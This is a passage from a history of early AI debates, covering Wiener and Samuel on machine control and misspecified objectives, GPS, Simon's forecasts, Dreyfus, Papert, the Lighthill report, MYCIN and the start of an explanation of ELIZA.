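Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, adding that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put in comes out. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives the sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" included. Samuel argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

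This is a good answer to the passage about the slave, because a machine with no purposes of its own has no reason to dominate anyone. Wiener did not insist on the point for long. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, he said that if people came to harm through machines cleverer than themselves, it would be suicide and not assassination. He added that machines would not declare war unless people set things up so that they would.

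Samuel's claim that nothing comes out except what somebody put in is true if "put in" covers everything that follows from the program and the games it plays, though this does little to reassure a programmer who cannot work out what follows. The claim is false if "put in" covers only what the programmer foresaw, because Samuel left his own program to find the weights. Wiener drew this distinction in 1964. He granted that the designer had in one sense built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but said that a designer who had foreseen all its habits would have had no difficulty in beating it.

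Samuel concedes in his reply the premise Wiener needed for his argument about badly stated objectives. The bottle factory bankrupts its programmer by carrying out his intentions "as specified in advance". Wiener had invited some of the confusion with his genies and sorcerers, but he used these stories because the magic in them carries out requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Pessimists Archive quotes an article that Wiener drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the newspaper never printed. In it, he already warned that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked.

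Lacking a will does not make a machine slower, so people still need time to respond to what it does, just as they need time to get out of the way of a falling rock.

Burck reported a fuller version of Samuel's case in 1964. Samuel liked to say that the limits of the computer were in man and not in the machine. He expected programs that would rewrite their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines, but he argued that people would first have to show the machine how to do these things. To do that, he said, people would need still greater understanding, and their control would grow with it.

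This reply addresses control, but it assumes that nobody can build a capable machine without understanding the work it does. Samuel had come close to building one. He wrote in 1959 that he had been unable to define some of the concepts expert players used, and that he had discovered some of his features more or less by accident. He understood the learning procedure much better than he understood checkers, yet the program beat him. In his 1980 epilogue, he called its progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than evidence of a good method. If speed can substitute for understanding, a machine's abilities may grow faster than its maker's understanding of them.

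Samuel did allow that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which could act independently of them. He thought reproducing the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. His 1959 paper had described a similar approach, in which a randomly connected network learns through reward and punishment. He thought this should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off. He preferred programs organised to learn one thing, although somebody had to rewrite them for each new job. His assurances about human control apply best to those programs.

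Samuel did not want to limit AI to a few technical jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote of perplexing problems that people ought "in all justice" to delegate to machines.

### "Render unto man"

By then the division of work had become a practical matter. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later (Hong, 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*). In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener adapted a rule from the Gospels: "Render unto man the things which are man's", and give the computer what belongs to the computer. He used it to reject both the gadget worshipper's wish to hand everything over to machines and the belief that any mechanical aid to thought is blasphemy.

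The rule leaves open which work belongs to people and which to machines, but Wiener's discussion of games offers a way to decide. He wrote that a game-playing machine could take over any function that has a clear, objective criterion of merit. Checkers has such a criterion because there is no doubt about who has won, even when there may be great doubt about how to win. The machine can therefore improve without help by playing thousands of games and counting its wins, but it has nothing to learn from if nobody can state what counts as success.

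A clear criterion is not enough, however. A factory's bottle count and the score in a war game are as clear as the result of a checkers game. In the 1964 interview, Wiener said that the criterion had to be what people really want and not "a formalization of what you want". In a game like checkers the two are the same, because the rules define winning and people want nothing else from the machine's play. Elsewhere, somebody has to check that they agree. A machine may therefore run alone where people can write formal rules for success that capture everything they care about, but otherwise it needs a human critic.

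Wiener's fullest example was translation. The usual standard is that a translation should give its readers the same impression as the original gives its own. Wiener suggested a more practical check, in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and an independent machine translates it back. A person who knows English then judges whether the result is recognisably equivalent to the original. He called this check necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines that both left a difficult word in English, for example, would pass without having translated it. The check also still depends on a person's judgement, and Wiener did not believe that linguists could write rules to replace that person, then or in the foreseeable future.

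He therefore proposed a joint system. The machine would produce several versions of each sentence that obeyed the grammar and the dictionary, and an expert translator would choose the one that best fitted the sense. The expert would also teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. One linguist could then handle much more text. Wiener added that the machine might eventually learn enough to work without a teacher, apart from an occasional refresher course. So the division of work could shift, since a machine could take over the translator's part by learning from a person who recognised good translations, even if nobody had written the rules for producing them.

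Wiener thought that all this applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis. A machine could help pick out the facts a doctor would use, but it did not need to finish the diagnosis alone. He predicted, without giving figures, that a "closed, permanent policy" in a medical machine would sooner or later cause much illness and many deaths. His objection was partly that such a policy was permanent, because he said people have to keep adapting machines to current conditions as the arts and sciences change. That part of the objection would not apply to a machine that doctors regularly corrected, but he still wanted a doctor to complete the diagnosis.

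These are limits on the machines' authority. Wiener expected machines to be useful in translation and medicine and did not want to keep them out of either. He admired systems that combine people and machines, and he belonged to a group working on artificial limbs. In one design, the patient decides what to do with a motorised hand and controls it through electrical signals from the muscles left in the forearm. Pressure gauges in the fingers send sensations back to the skin.

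In the U.S. News & World Report interview he also said that it was not economical to make computers do things that people did much better, such as handling data that had not yet "jelled". He recommended computers for bookkeeping, selling tickets and keeping records. Asked whether people were using computers intelligently, he said they were in 10 per cent of cases.

### Other ways of drawing the line

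Burck quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser's view that computer intelligence is shallow in its motives because it does not grow and has no emotional basis. Neisser thought this shallowness did not matter in technical applications, where the criteria of success are relatively simple, but was extremely important in social, business, economic, military, moral and government decisions, where the criteria are as subtle as human thinking.

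Neisser's reason is much the same as Wiener's, but his list of subjects is a cruder guide than that reason. Running a bottle factory looks technical, yet the criterion for running it can be badly wrong. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, whose article in *Science* Burck also discusses, gave the example of a computer that plots a new highway's route from physical factors. This is ordinary engineering, but the calculation may ignore how ugly the road will be. Working out how many tickets remain for sale, by contrast, is a business decision with a simple right answer. A rule that kept machines to technical work would therefore allow the highway program and might forbid the ticket machine.

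Burck thought that such warnings were one-sided and based on supposition rather than experience. He argued that businesses had good reason to be careful, because a company that left its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. This is a fair reply about bottle factories, where a firm that fails because it chose a foolish objective can be replaced by another, but competition offers much less protection where the first failure may be irreversible.

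### A war without experts

Wiener wanted a competent critic to check any doubtful criterion, but he thought that there could not be one for atomic war. He defined an expert as someone with experience, and nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. He considered even ordinary war games unreliable, and repeated the saying that good generals fight the last war and bad ones the war before that. But in periods of frequent war, armies had veterans who could recognise an absurd result. The hunger, disease and demoralisation that would follow an atomic war could only be guessed at, and he thought that the military and the missile companies had an interest in assuming as little damage as possible.

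A critic of the kind Wiener described teaches a machine by correcting its mistakes, as a translator might correct a thousand bad sentences. Nobody could teach a machine about nuclear war this way, because it would take many wars. One could object that his definition is too strict, since doctors and physicists knew a good deal about what atomic weapons did to Hiroshima, and strategists could study how governments behave in a crisis. But that knowledge would not have given them repeated mistakes to correct.

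Wiener also did not trust "failsafe" devices to fill the gap. These make a machine fail harmlessly, so that a broken pump, for example, empties itself instead of exploding. He thought them legitimate and useful against a danger that engineers already understood, but of very little value against one that nobody had yet recognised.

Human commanders lack expertise as well, since they have not fought an atomic war either. Wiener did not try to show that people would decide well, and in the interview he still wanted machines to help. He asked for systems that would show what happens if somebody pushes the button in various circumstances, and especially when not to push it. Such a system would have to rely on the same conjectures that he distrusted in the war games. His preference for advice against pushing is easier to defend, because a country that wrongly holds its fire can usually fire later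 but cannot take back a strike. The exception is a country whose weapons are about to be destroyed by an incoming attack, which the builders of missile-warning computers could not ignore.

### Samuel's comments of 1981

Wiener died in 1964. Samuel returned to their disagreement in 1981, after P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper of Wiener's from the early 1950s. In a covering letter of 4 March, Samuel (1981) wrote that it had been very difficult to disagree with Wiener as much as he did and still write a satisfactory review.

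Samuel thought Wiener's early paper level-headed. In it Wiener had denied that machines would soon turn speech into writing, translate languages and do the work of file clerks and librarians without human intervention. He had expected more from the automatic factory. Samuel replied that storing and processing information had become the computer's principal use, while the automatic factory was still not fully realised, partly because people had underestimated how much even menial factory work depends on vision. In the previous day's draft, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) says that Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible, a remark he left out of the later version.

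This counts seriously against Wiener as a forecaster of what machines would do well, but less against his rule. Samuel quotes him as doubting that machines would do this work without human intervention, and a great deal of information processing in 1981 still relied on people to supply the input and use the output.

Samuel also quoted Wiener's early view that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He called this conclusion still valid. It is close to what he had written against Wiener in 1960, and it also applies to the bottle factory. Samuel rejected Wiener's later writing, in which he saw an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. In his drafts, he complained that people who shared Wiener's outlook were blaming the computer for human failings. He also wrote there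 that it was ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer would make a very large contribution to progress.

By 1981 computers had a good record, but mostly in the kind of work Wiener had recommended for them, such as handling bank accounts and airline tickets. Hardly anyone had yet given a learning machine the power to take fast, irreversible action, which was the case he had warned about.

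## From general problem solving to specialised systems, 1957 to 1987

While Wiener and Samuel argued about whether people could control capable machines, other scientists and philosophers disagreed about whether anyone could build them. This mattered to the debate over limits of every kind, because there is no need to prohibit work that computers cannot do. Much of the disagreement concerned a program that, unlike Samuel's, was not designed for a particular subject.

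### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in symbolic logic. Its methods came largely from its designers' own habits and suited only logic. The three then asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and wrote a second program to solve problems the way the students seemed to. They presented this program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and *Computers and Automation* (1959) printed the paper.

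GPS describes every problem in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards or a legal move turns one chess position into the next. The program compares the current object with the goal object, picks out a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator cannot be used yet, the program treats making it usable as a new problem and works on it in the same way.

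The paper illustrates this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which his car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the staff don't know he needs one, so he looks for a way to communicate and finds the telephone.

In one short logic puzzle, for example, GPS has to turn the statement "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It may swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and rewrite "if A then B" as "not A or B".

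| Statement so far | Most important difference from the goal | Rule that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | The two halves are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of the "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | There is an "if" where the goal has an "or" | Rewrite the "if" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of the "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

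In the second step, A stands for "not P", so "not A" is "not not P", which is P. GPS deals with differences between whole statements before differences between their parts, and it changes an "if" that should be an "or" before it corrects the order of the parts. It needs this ranking because removing one difference may create another. Its designers thought it was worth removing a difficult difference even if doing so added an easier one.

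GPS's routines for comparing objects and choosing operators contained nothing about logic. With other lists of objects, operators and differences, GPS could work on trigonometry, and it also solved the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. But people had to write those lists, and they could do so only for problems whose goal was a definite object.

### Simon's forecasts

Simon expected computers to move beyond such problems. On 14 November 1957 he spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and the text appeared as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also predicted that by then a computer would write music that critics accepted as having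 considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the argument behind these forecasts. Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for judging a school system. He said that most important business decisions were ill-structured. Simon thought computers would soon take on such decisions, whereas Wiener later wanted to reserve them for people because they lack a clear criterion of success. Simon admitted that he had few examples, which included a program that learned to distinguish two written characters,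 a computer that designed small electric motors, and one at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina.

In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that people usually quote this sentence without its context. Simon was discussing comparative advantage. For example, a machine might process 100 invoices or cut two heads of hair in an hour, while a person might process five invoices or cut one head. The machine is better at both jobs, but each haircut means 50 fewer invoices from the machine and only five fewer from the person, so the person should cut the hair. Simon therefore expected people to keep many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services. His forecast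 of what machines would be able to do was still far too early.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined these forecasts for RAND two years before the first of them fell due. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that researchers throughout the field had quickly succeeded at easy versions of their tasks and then made little further progress. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had given the proof in about AD 300. Five American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, now thought the outlook for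 fully automatic, high-quality translation was grim.

Dreyfus thought that programs kept running into difficulties because people handle information in ways that a digital computer cannot. One of his examples was a chess player who, while thinking aloud, noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and then worked out how to attack it. Working out the attack is a search through possible moves, which a computer can do. But Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus suggested that cues from all over the board make a certain area look promising without the player considering them one by one. He called this fringe consciousness, after the psychologist William James.

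Dreyfus also thought that people can see what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had given one program the ability to plan by ignoring minor features of a logic problem. They first sorted the twelve logic rules into eight that made large changes and four that made small ones. Dreyfus objected that the insight lay in this sorting, which the programmers had done themselves before the program ran.

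His other example was language. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, yet people make the phrase only as exact as the occasion requires. Dreyfus borrowed a harder case, the sentence "The box was in the pen," from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It comes after a boy called John has looked for his toy box and found it. An English reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, and that an electronic encyclopedia would not help because the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite.

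From these examples Dreyfus drew up a map of intelligent work.

| Kind of work | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Non-formal | Riddles, real translation, recognising varied or distorted patterns | No success |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Success |
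| Complex formal | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Slight success |

He supported the map with an argument from horse racing. A program can take account of a horse's age, jockey and past results, but a race may also depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. A second program could not choose the relevant facts for the first, because it would need a third to guide it.

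Dreyfus compared researchers who expected steady progress to the alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver kept them trying to make gold. He did accept that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain obeys physical laws, but he thought the equations were unknown and would take far too long to solve. He also wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and better programs might go. For the time being he wanted people and computers to work together. In chess, for example, a player would spot the promising area and a machine would calculate the variations.

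This looks much like Wiener's translator who chooses among a machine's drafts. But Dreyfus wanted a person to do the part he thought the machine could not do, whereas Wiener wanted someone to judge whether the machine was doing what people wanted.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the same institute, replied in January 1968 with an angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In another article, Dreyfus had doubted that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968) answered that engineers routinely calculate whether a given arm can reach a ball in time, and that the existential philosophers Dreyfus cited had nothing to add to the calculation.

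Papert complained that Dreyfus considered only the most obvious method for each task and, when it failed, declared the task impossible. Dreyfus worried, for instance, about how long a computer would take to find an item in a huge list, as if it had to read every entry. But a computer can search an alphabetical list of a million names in about 20 comparisons by looking at the middle name, discarding the half that cannot contain the right one, and repeating. Fast search does not answer Bar-Hillel's objection, though, because a program must first have some reason to look up the sizes of pens.

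Dreyfus had separated checkers from chess partly because he believed a program could explore all the possibilities in checkers as many as 20 moves ahead. Papert took 7 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in checkers, and 30 in chess. A complete search 20 moves deep in checkers would then cover 7²⁰ sequences, or about 8 × 10¹⁶. At the 7.5 milliseconds that Samuel's program needed to score a position, this would take roughly 19 million years. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation recognised no number between "twenty" and "enormous". A search six moves deep covers about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. Chess is much harder, but the difference is one of quantity, and a faster computer or a better way of discarding poor moves can reduce it.

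Papert thought the horse-racing argument compared machines with people who do not exist. A program that doesn't know about the jockey's quarrel will sometimes lose to a bettor who does, but so will most other bettors, because they don't know about it either.

Papert also arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He now protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, then Dreyfus's way of locating the limits of computers had already failed once. If it wasn't, Papert argued, then those limits lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary people were not deluding themselves.

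Papert's memo is more damaging to Dreyfus's arguments than to his survey of the field. Papert said he was not debating the conclusions, and he did not offer a program that could translate Russian well. He denied that the field was stagnant and compared it with aviation, where pioneers built whole aeroplanes but later engineers each worked on a small part of one. He may have been right, but an outsider would find it hard to tell such a field from a stagnant one.

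Papert saw a danger in relying on what computers could not do to keep them out of human affairs. He sympathised with people who feared for their culture and its values, but thought it cowardly of them to seek comfort from philosophers who promised that computers would advance no further.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the debate over what computers could do became a debate about research funding. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science, was getting more and more applications for work on AI, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it, with comments by four other scientists, in the *Lighthill Report*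 (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- A, for advanced automation, covered programs that replace people in a particular job, such as reading print, translating, or working out a compound's structure from laboratory data.
- C, for computer-based study of the central nervous system, covered models of memory, vision and other functions, which scientists could compare with experiments on people and animals.
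- B, for bridge, and also for building robots, covered machines that mimic a set of human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or using language, without doing a useful job. They usually operated in a toy world such as a chessboard or a table with coloured blocks.

Lighthill approved of categories A and C because each had a clear purpose and neighbouring fields that could test its results. Automation programs faced tough competition from ordinary engineering. A British automatic landing system that used no AI, for example, had satisfied the authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million times. In psychology, computer models had helped to eliminate theories that could not be made to work. But work on robots had to be justified mainly by what it contributed to the other two categories, and he thought it contributed little. Researchers needed a great deal of computer time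 just to distinguish simple objects, and they had found it extremely difficult to give a robot even the kind of coordination that an octopus can learn.

Lighthill's general explanation for these disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine a set of facts grows much faster than the number of facts. A program that tries every group of three facts must try 120 groups if it has 10 facts, 161,700 if it has 100, and about 166 million if it has 1,000. The growth is faster still in problems that need a long chain of steps. If a program has ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill concluded that bigger computers would not solve this problem for programs that relied on general methods of deduction.

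Some programs avoided the combinatorial explosion by using knowledge that people had put into them. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from measurements, succeeded because its makers had studied in detail how the two were related. The best chess programs, which played about as well as county club players in England, relied on a scoring formula that came entirely from human experience. In Lighthill's view, the intelligence in these programs came from people, and the computer added speed and reliability.

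Lighthill separately discussed the work of the American researcher Terry Winograd, whose program could converse in English about moving blocks on an imaginary table. He admired the program greatly. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

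Lighthill therefore predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split up. Its successful parts would join the fields that used them, and building general robots would lose prestige and then funding. A general-purpose program with human problem-solving abilities seemed "as remote as ever", and he thought it unrealistic to expect one with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century. He declined to speculate about the twenty-first. He thought that general systems did not work, but he did not propose forbidding them. A funding body that agreed with him could stop most research on them without a ban.

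### The replies to Lighthill

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest of the published comments. He objected that Lighthill had defined category B in a way that was bound to make it look bad, as work that borrowed its ideas from the neighbouring categories and existed to serve them. He proposed that B should stand for basic research into what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, regardless of whether the brain uses them or they have any immediate use.

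John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, made the same point in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who solves it. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead for its own sake. He added that people in AI had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it.

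McCarthy also had a good answer about the landing system, which worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and somebody had guaranteed that the runway was straight and clear. A system that had to find an unprepared dirt strip, distinguish it from a road and avoid cows would need AI. Specialised engineering may succeed, then, because people have first arranged the surroundings to suit it. That is often sensible, but it leaves out jobs where nobody can do so.

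McCarthy said the field suffered from a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked. He also blamed the inventors of general schemes such as GPS for believing that any kind of knowledge would fit into them, and for publishing forecasts based on that belief. He still expected that one such scheme would eventually prove adequate.

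Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh group had the most to lose, wrote a comment for the published report. In June 1973 he, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution, and the BBC filmed it. Michie's colleagues had built Freddy, a robot with a television camera and a gripper that could find the parts of a toy car in a jumbled heap and assemble them. Freddy helped Michie's case more than any definition of category B, because factory machines of the time generally needed every part in a fixed place, and the robot had come out of the research that Lighthill considered least likely to be useful.

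The overview that accompanies the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. According to a standard history that Muehlhauser quotes, the report formed the basis for ending government support at all but two universities. Research continued on a smaller scale, and AI became a major British programme again only after a review meeting in September 1982, as part of the Alvey Programme for computing.

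The report's influence outside Britain is less clear. American funding for machine translation had already ended after an official review in 1966, and histories of AI differ on whether the mid-1970s were an AI winter or the start of a boom. Researchers were less optimistic than Simon's forecasts might suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years.

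### MYCIN and the expert systems

In the 1970s many researchers turned from general methods to expert systems, programs that contain a specialist's knowledge of one subject. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors typed single words or standard phrases to answer its questions about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory results. The program could also explain its reasoning, so that doctors could decide whether to accept its advice.

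MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred rules, each with a condition and a conclusion. A typical rule was that if an organism was rod-shaped, did not hold a certain laboratory stain and grew without oxygen, there was evidence of strength 0.6 that it belonged to the genus *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from its goal. To choose a drug it had to identify the organism, so it looked for rules that could do so, then asked the doctor for the facts those rules required.

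The 0.6 is a certainty factor. These factors run from −1, for certainly false, to 1, for certainly true, and came from the experts' judgement and not from counting cases. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

If the rules have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the second rule removes half of the remaining doubt. If a rule's condition was uncertain, MYCIN reduced the rule's strength in proportion, so a certainty of 0.5 would reduce 0.6 to 0.3. This method let doctors add a rule without working out how it interacted with all the others. But the formula treated each rule as separate evidence, so if two rules relied on what was really the same sign of infection, MYCIN counted it twice.

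In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They collected ten recommended treatments for each of ten meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the rest came from five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident doctor and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments without knowing which came from a computer. Each judge assessed all ten cases, so every prescriber could receive up to 80 favourable ratings.

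| Prescriber | Treatments rated acceptable, out of 80 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65 |
| Best of the five Stanford specialists | 50 | 62.5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5 |
| Lowest-rated of the five specialists | 34 | 42.5 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings, too few to show that it was better. The low scores also show how much the judges disagreed with the prescribers and with one another. But the result was strong evidence that a computer could make judgements of this kind, and because the judges were blinded, they could not mark MYCIN down for being a machine. The test covered the work MYCIN was designed to do, using cases that people had already written up.

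Businesses soon built their own expert systems. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to work out the components of customers' computer orders. Muehlhauser cites estimates that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986, and that DuPont had 100 systems in use and 500 more in development. These were successes for the specialised systems that Lighthill had recommended. In 1987, however, the market for the special computers that ran many expert systems collapsed, as cheaper general-purpose machines became fast enough to do the same work.

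### McCarthy's cholera patient

MYCIN never went into routine medical use. In his early 1980s lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy said he had asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell the program to doctors on cassettes. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. It had no information, for instance, on the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which scientists had come to understand only after the program was finished. Wiener had predicted this weakness in any medical machine with a permanent policy. Others told McCarthy that MYCIN was not close to usable outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limitations.

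McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. Given this information, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were over.

The program made this mistake because its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. They linked facts about a patient to a treatment without predicting what would happen next, so MYCIN could not have answered a question about the effects of giving somebody penicillin. This did little harm in the infections it was designed for, because the doctors who supplied the rules had already considered the effects of treatment. In cholera, however, the patient continues to lose fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria, and the program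 could not compare the speed of the two.

McCarthy thought everyday knowledge of this kind was hard to write as rules. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one, explain one or guess why there wasn't one. A MYCIN-style rule would capture only one of these uses. People also withdraw conclusions easily. Someone may plan to ask a friend with a car for a lift, drop the plan on learning that the car is being repaired, and revive it on hearing that the car will be ready in half an hour. In standard logic, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, and McCarthy was working on extensions in which it could.

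He did not claim that every program needed common sense. Chess programs did well without it, and he thought the answer for MYCIN was unclear, because the doctor was supposed to supply what the program lacked. A doctor would presumably know that cholera patients need fluids, and cholera was in any case outside MYCIN's subject. But keeping a system narrow does not make it safe to use alone. If the program cannot tell which patients it can handle, someone else has to, and that person needs to know more than the program does about the cases just outside its subject.

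### Which inabilities lasted

Computers have since done most of the specific tasks that these critics said were out of reach. As Conversable Economist notes, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1996 a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s, and AI has since proved much more important theorems. By the 1990s post offices and banks were using machines to recognise handwriting, which Lighthill had described as completely out of reach. Computers now also take dictation and translate well, and current language models easily interpret the word "pen" correctly in Bar-Hillel's example.

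Deep Blue also refuted some of the field's defenders. McCarthy had written that master-level chess would take more than improvements to the existing methods of search, and that programs would have to recognise patterns as strong players do. Deep Blue relied mainly on special hardware that could examine up to 200 million positions a second, together with a scoring formula that its makers refined with the help of chess masters. (McCarthy had also bet £250 that a program would beat the Scottish player David Levy by 1978, and lost.)

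Dreyfus was partly right about the programs of his day, but he mistook the limits of one style of programming for limits of digital computers. Neural networks later succeeded at translation and at recognising faces and speech, where lists of explicit rules had failed. They adjust many numerical weights in response to examples and find useful features that no programmer has listed, which is closer to Dreyfus's picture of many cues acting together than to GPS. But the networks run on digital computers, and nobody had to write down the equations of the brain to build them.

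Lighthill's forecast held up better, at least for the period it covered. No general-purpose program of the kind he described appeared before 2000, and much of AI did divide into specialities such as vision, speech and planning. Leading companies did not make general intelligence their stated aim again until later. But he was wrong to treat the need for human knowledge as a lasting obstacle to generality. He assumed that people would have to select the knowledge and enter it subject by subject, and did not foresee programs that could learn it from enormous quantities of ordinary writing.

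Any leading chatbot will now advise replacing a cholera patient's fluids, so the gap in knowledge that McCarthy found in MYCIN is no longer typical of computers. But his argument that a specialised task may need general knowledge has gained support. Microsoft's diagnostic program, MAI-DxO, for example, relies on general-purpose models to do a specialist's job.

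## Whether computers should judge and treat people, 1964 to 1979

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a much simpler program than MYCIN. It contained no medical knowledge, yet people confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could treat patients. This alarmed Weizenbaum. He came to argue that computers should not do certain tasks even if they could, whereas Dreyfus had argued that some tasks were impossible for them.

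### How ELIZA worked

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that looks for keywords in whatever the user types. Each keyword has patterns for splitting the sentence into pieces and templates for building a reply from those pieces. The program also swaps the first and second person, so that "my" becomes "your".

With a small invented set of rules, it might handle the sentence "The train was late, and I am tired of people shouting at me" like this:

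1. It finds no keyword before the comma, so it discards that part.
2. It recognises "I" as a keyword and swaps the first and second person, which gives "and you are tired of people shouting at you".
3. It splits this using a pattern attached to the keyword: any words, then "you are", then any words.
4. It puts the last piece after the stock phrase "How long have you been".

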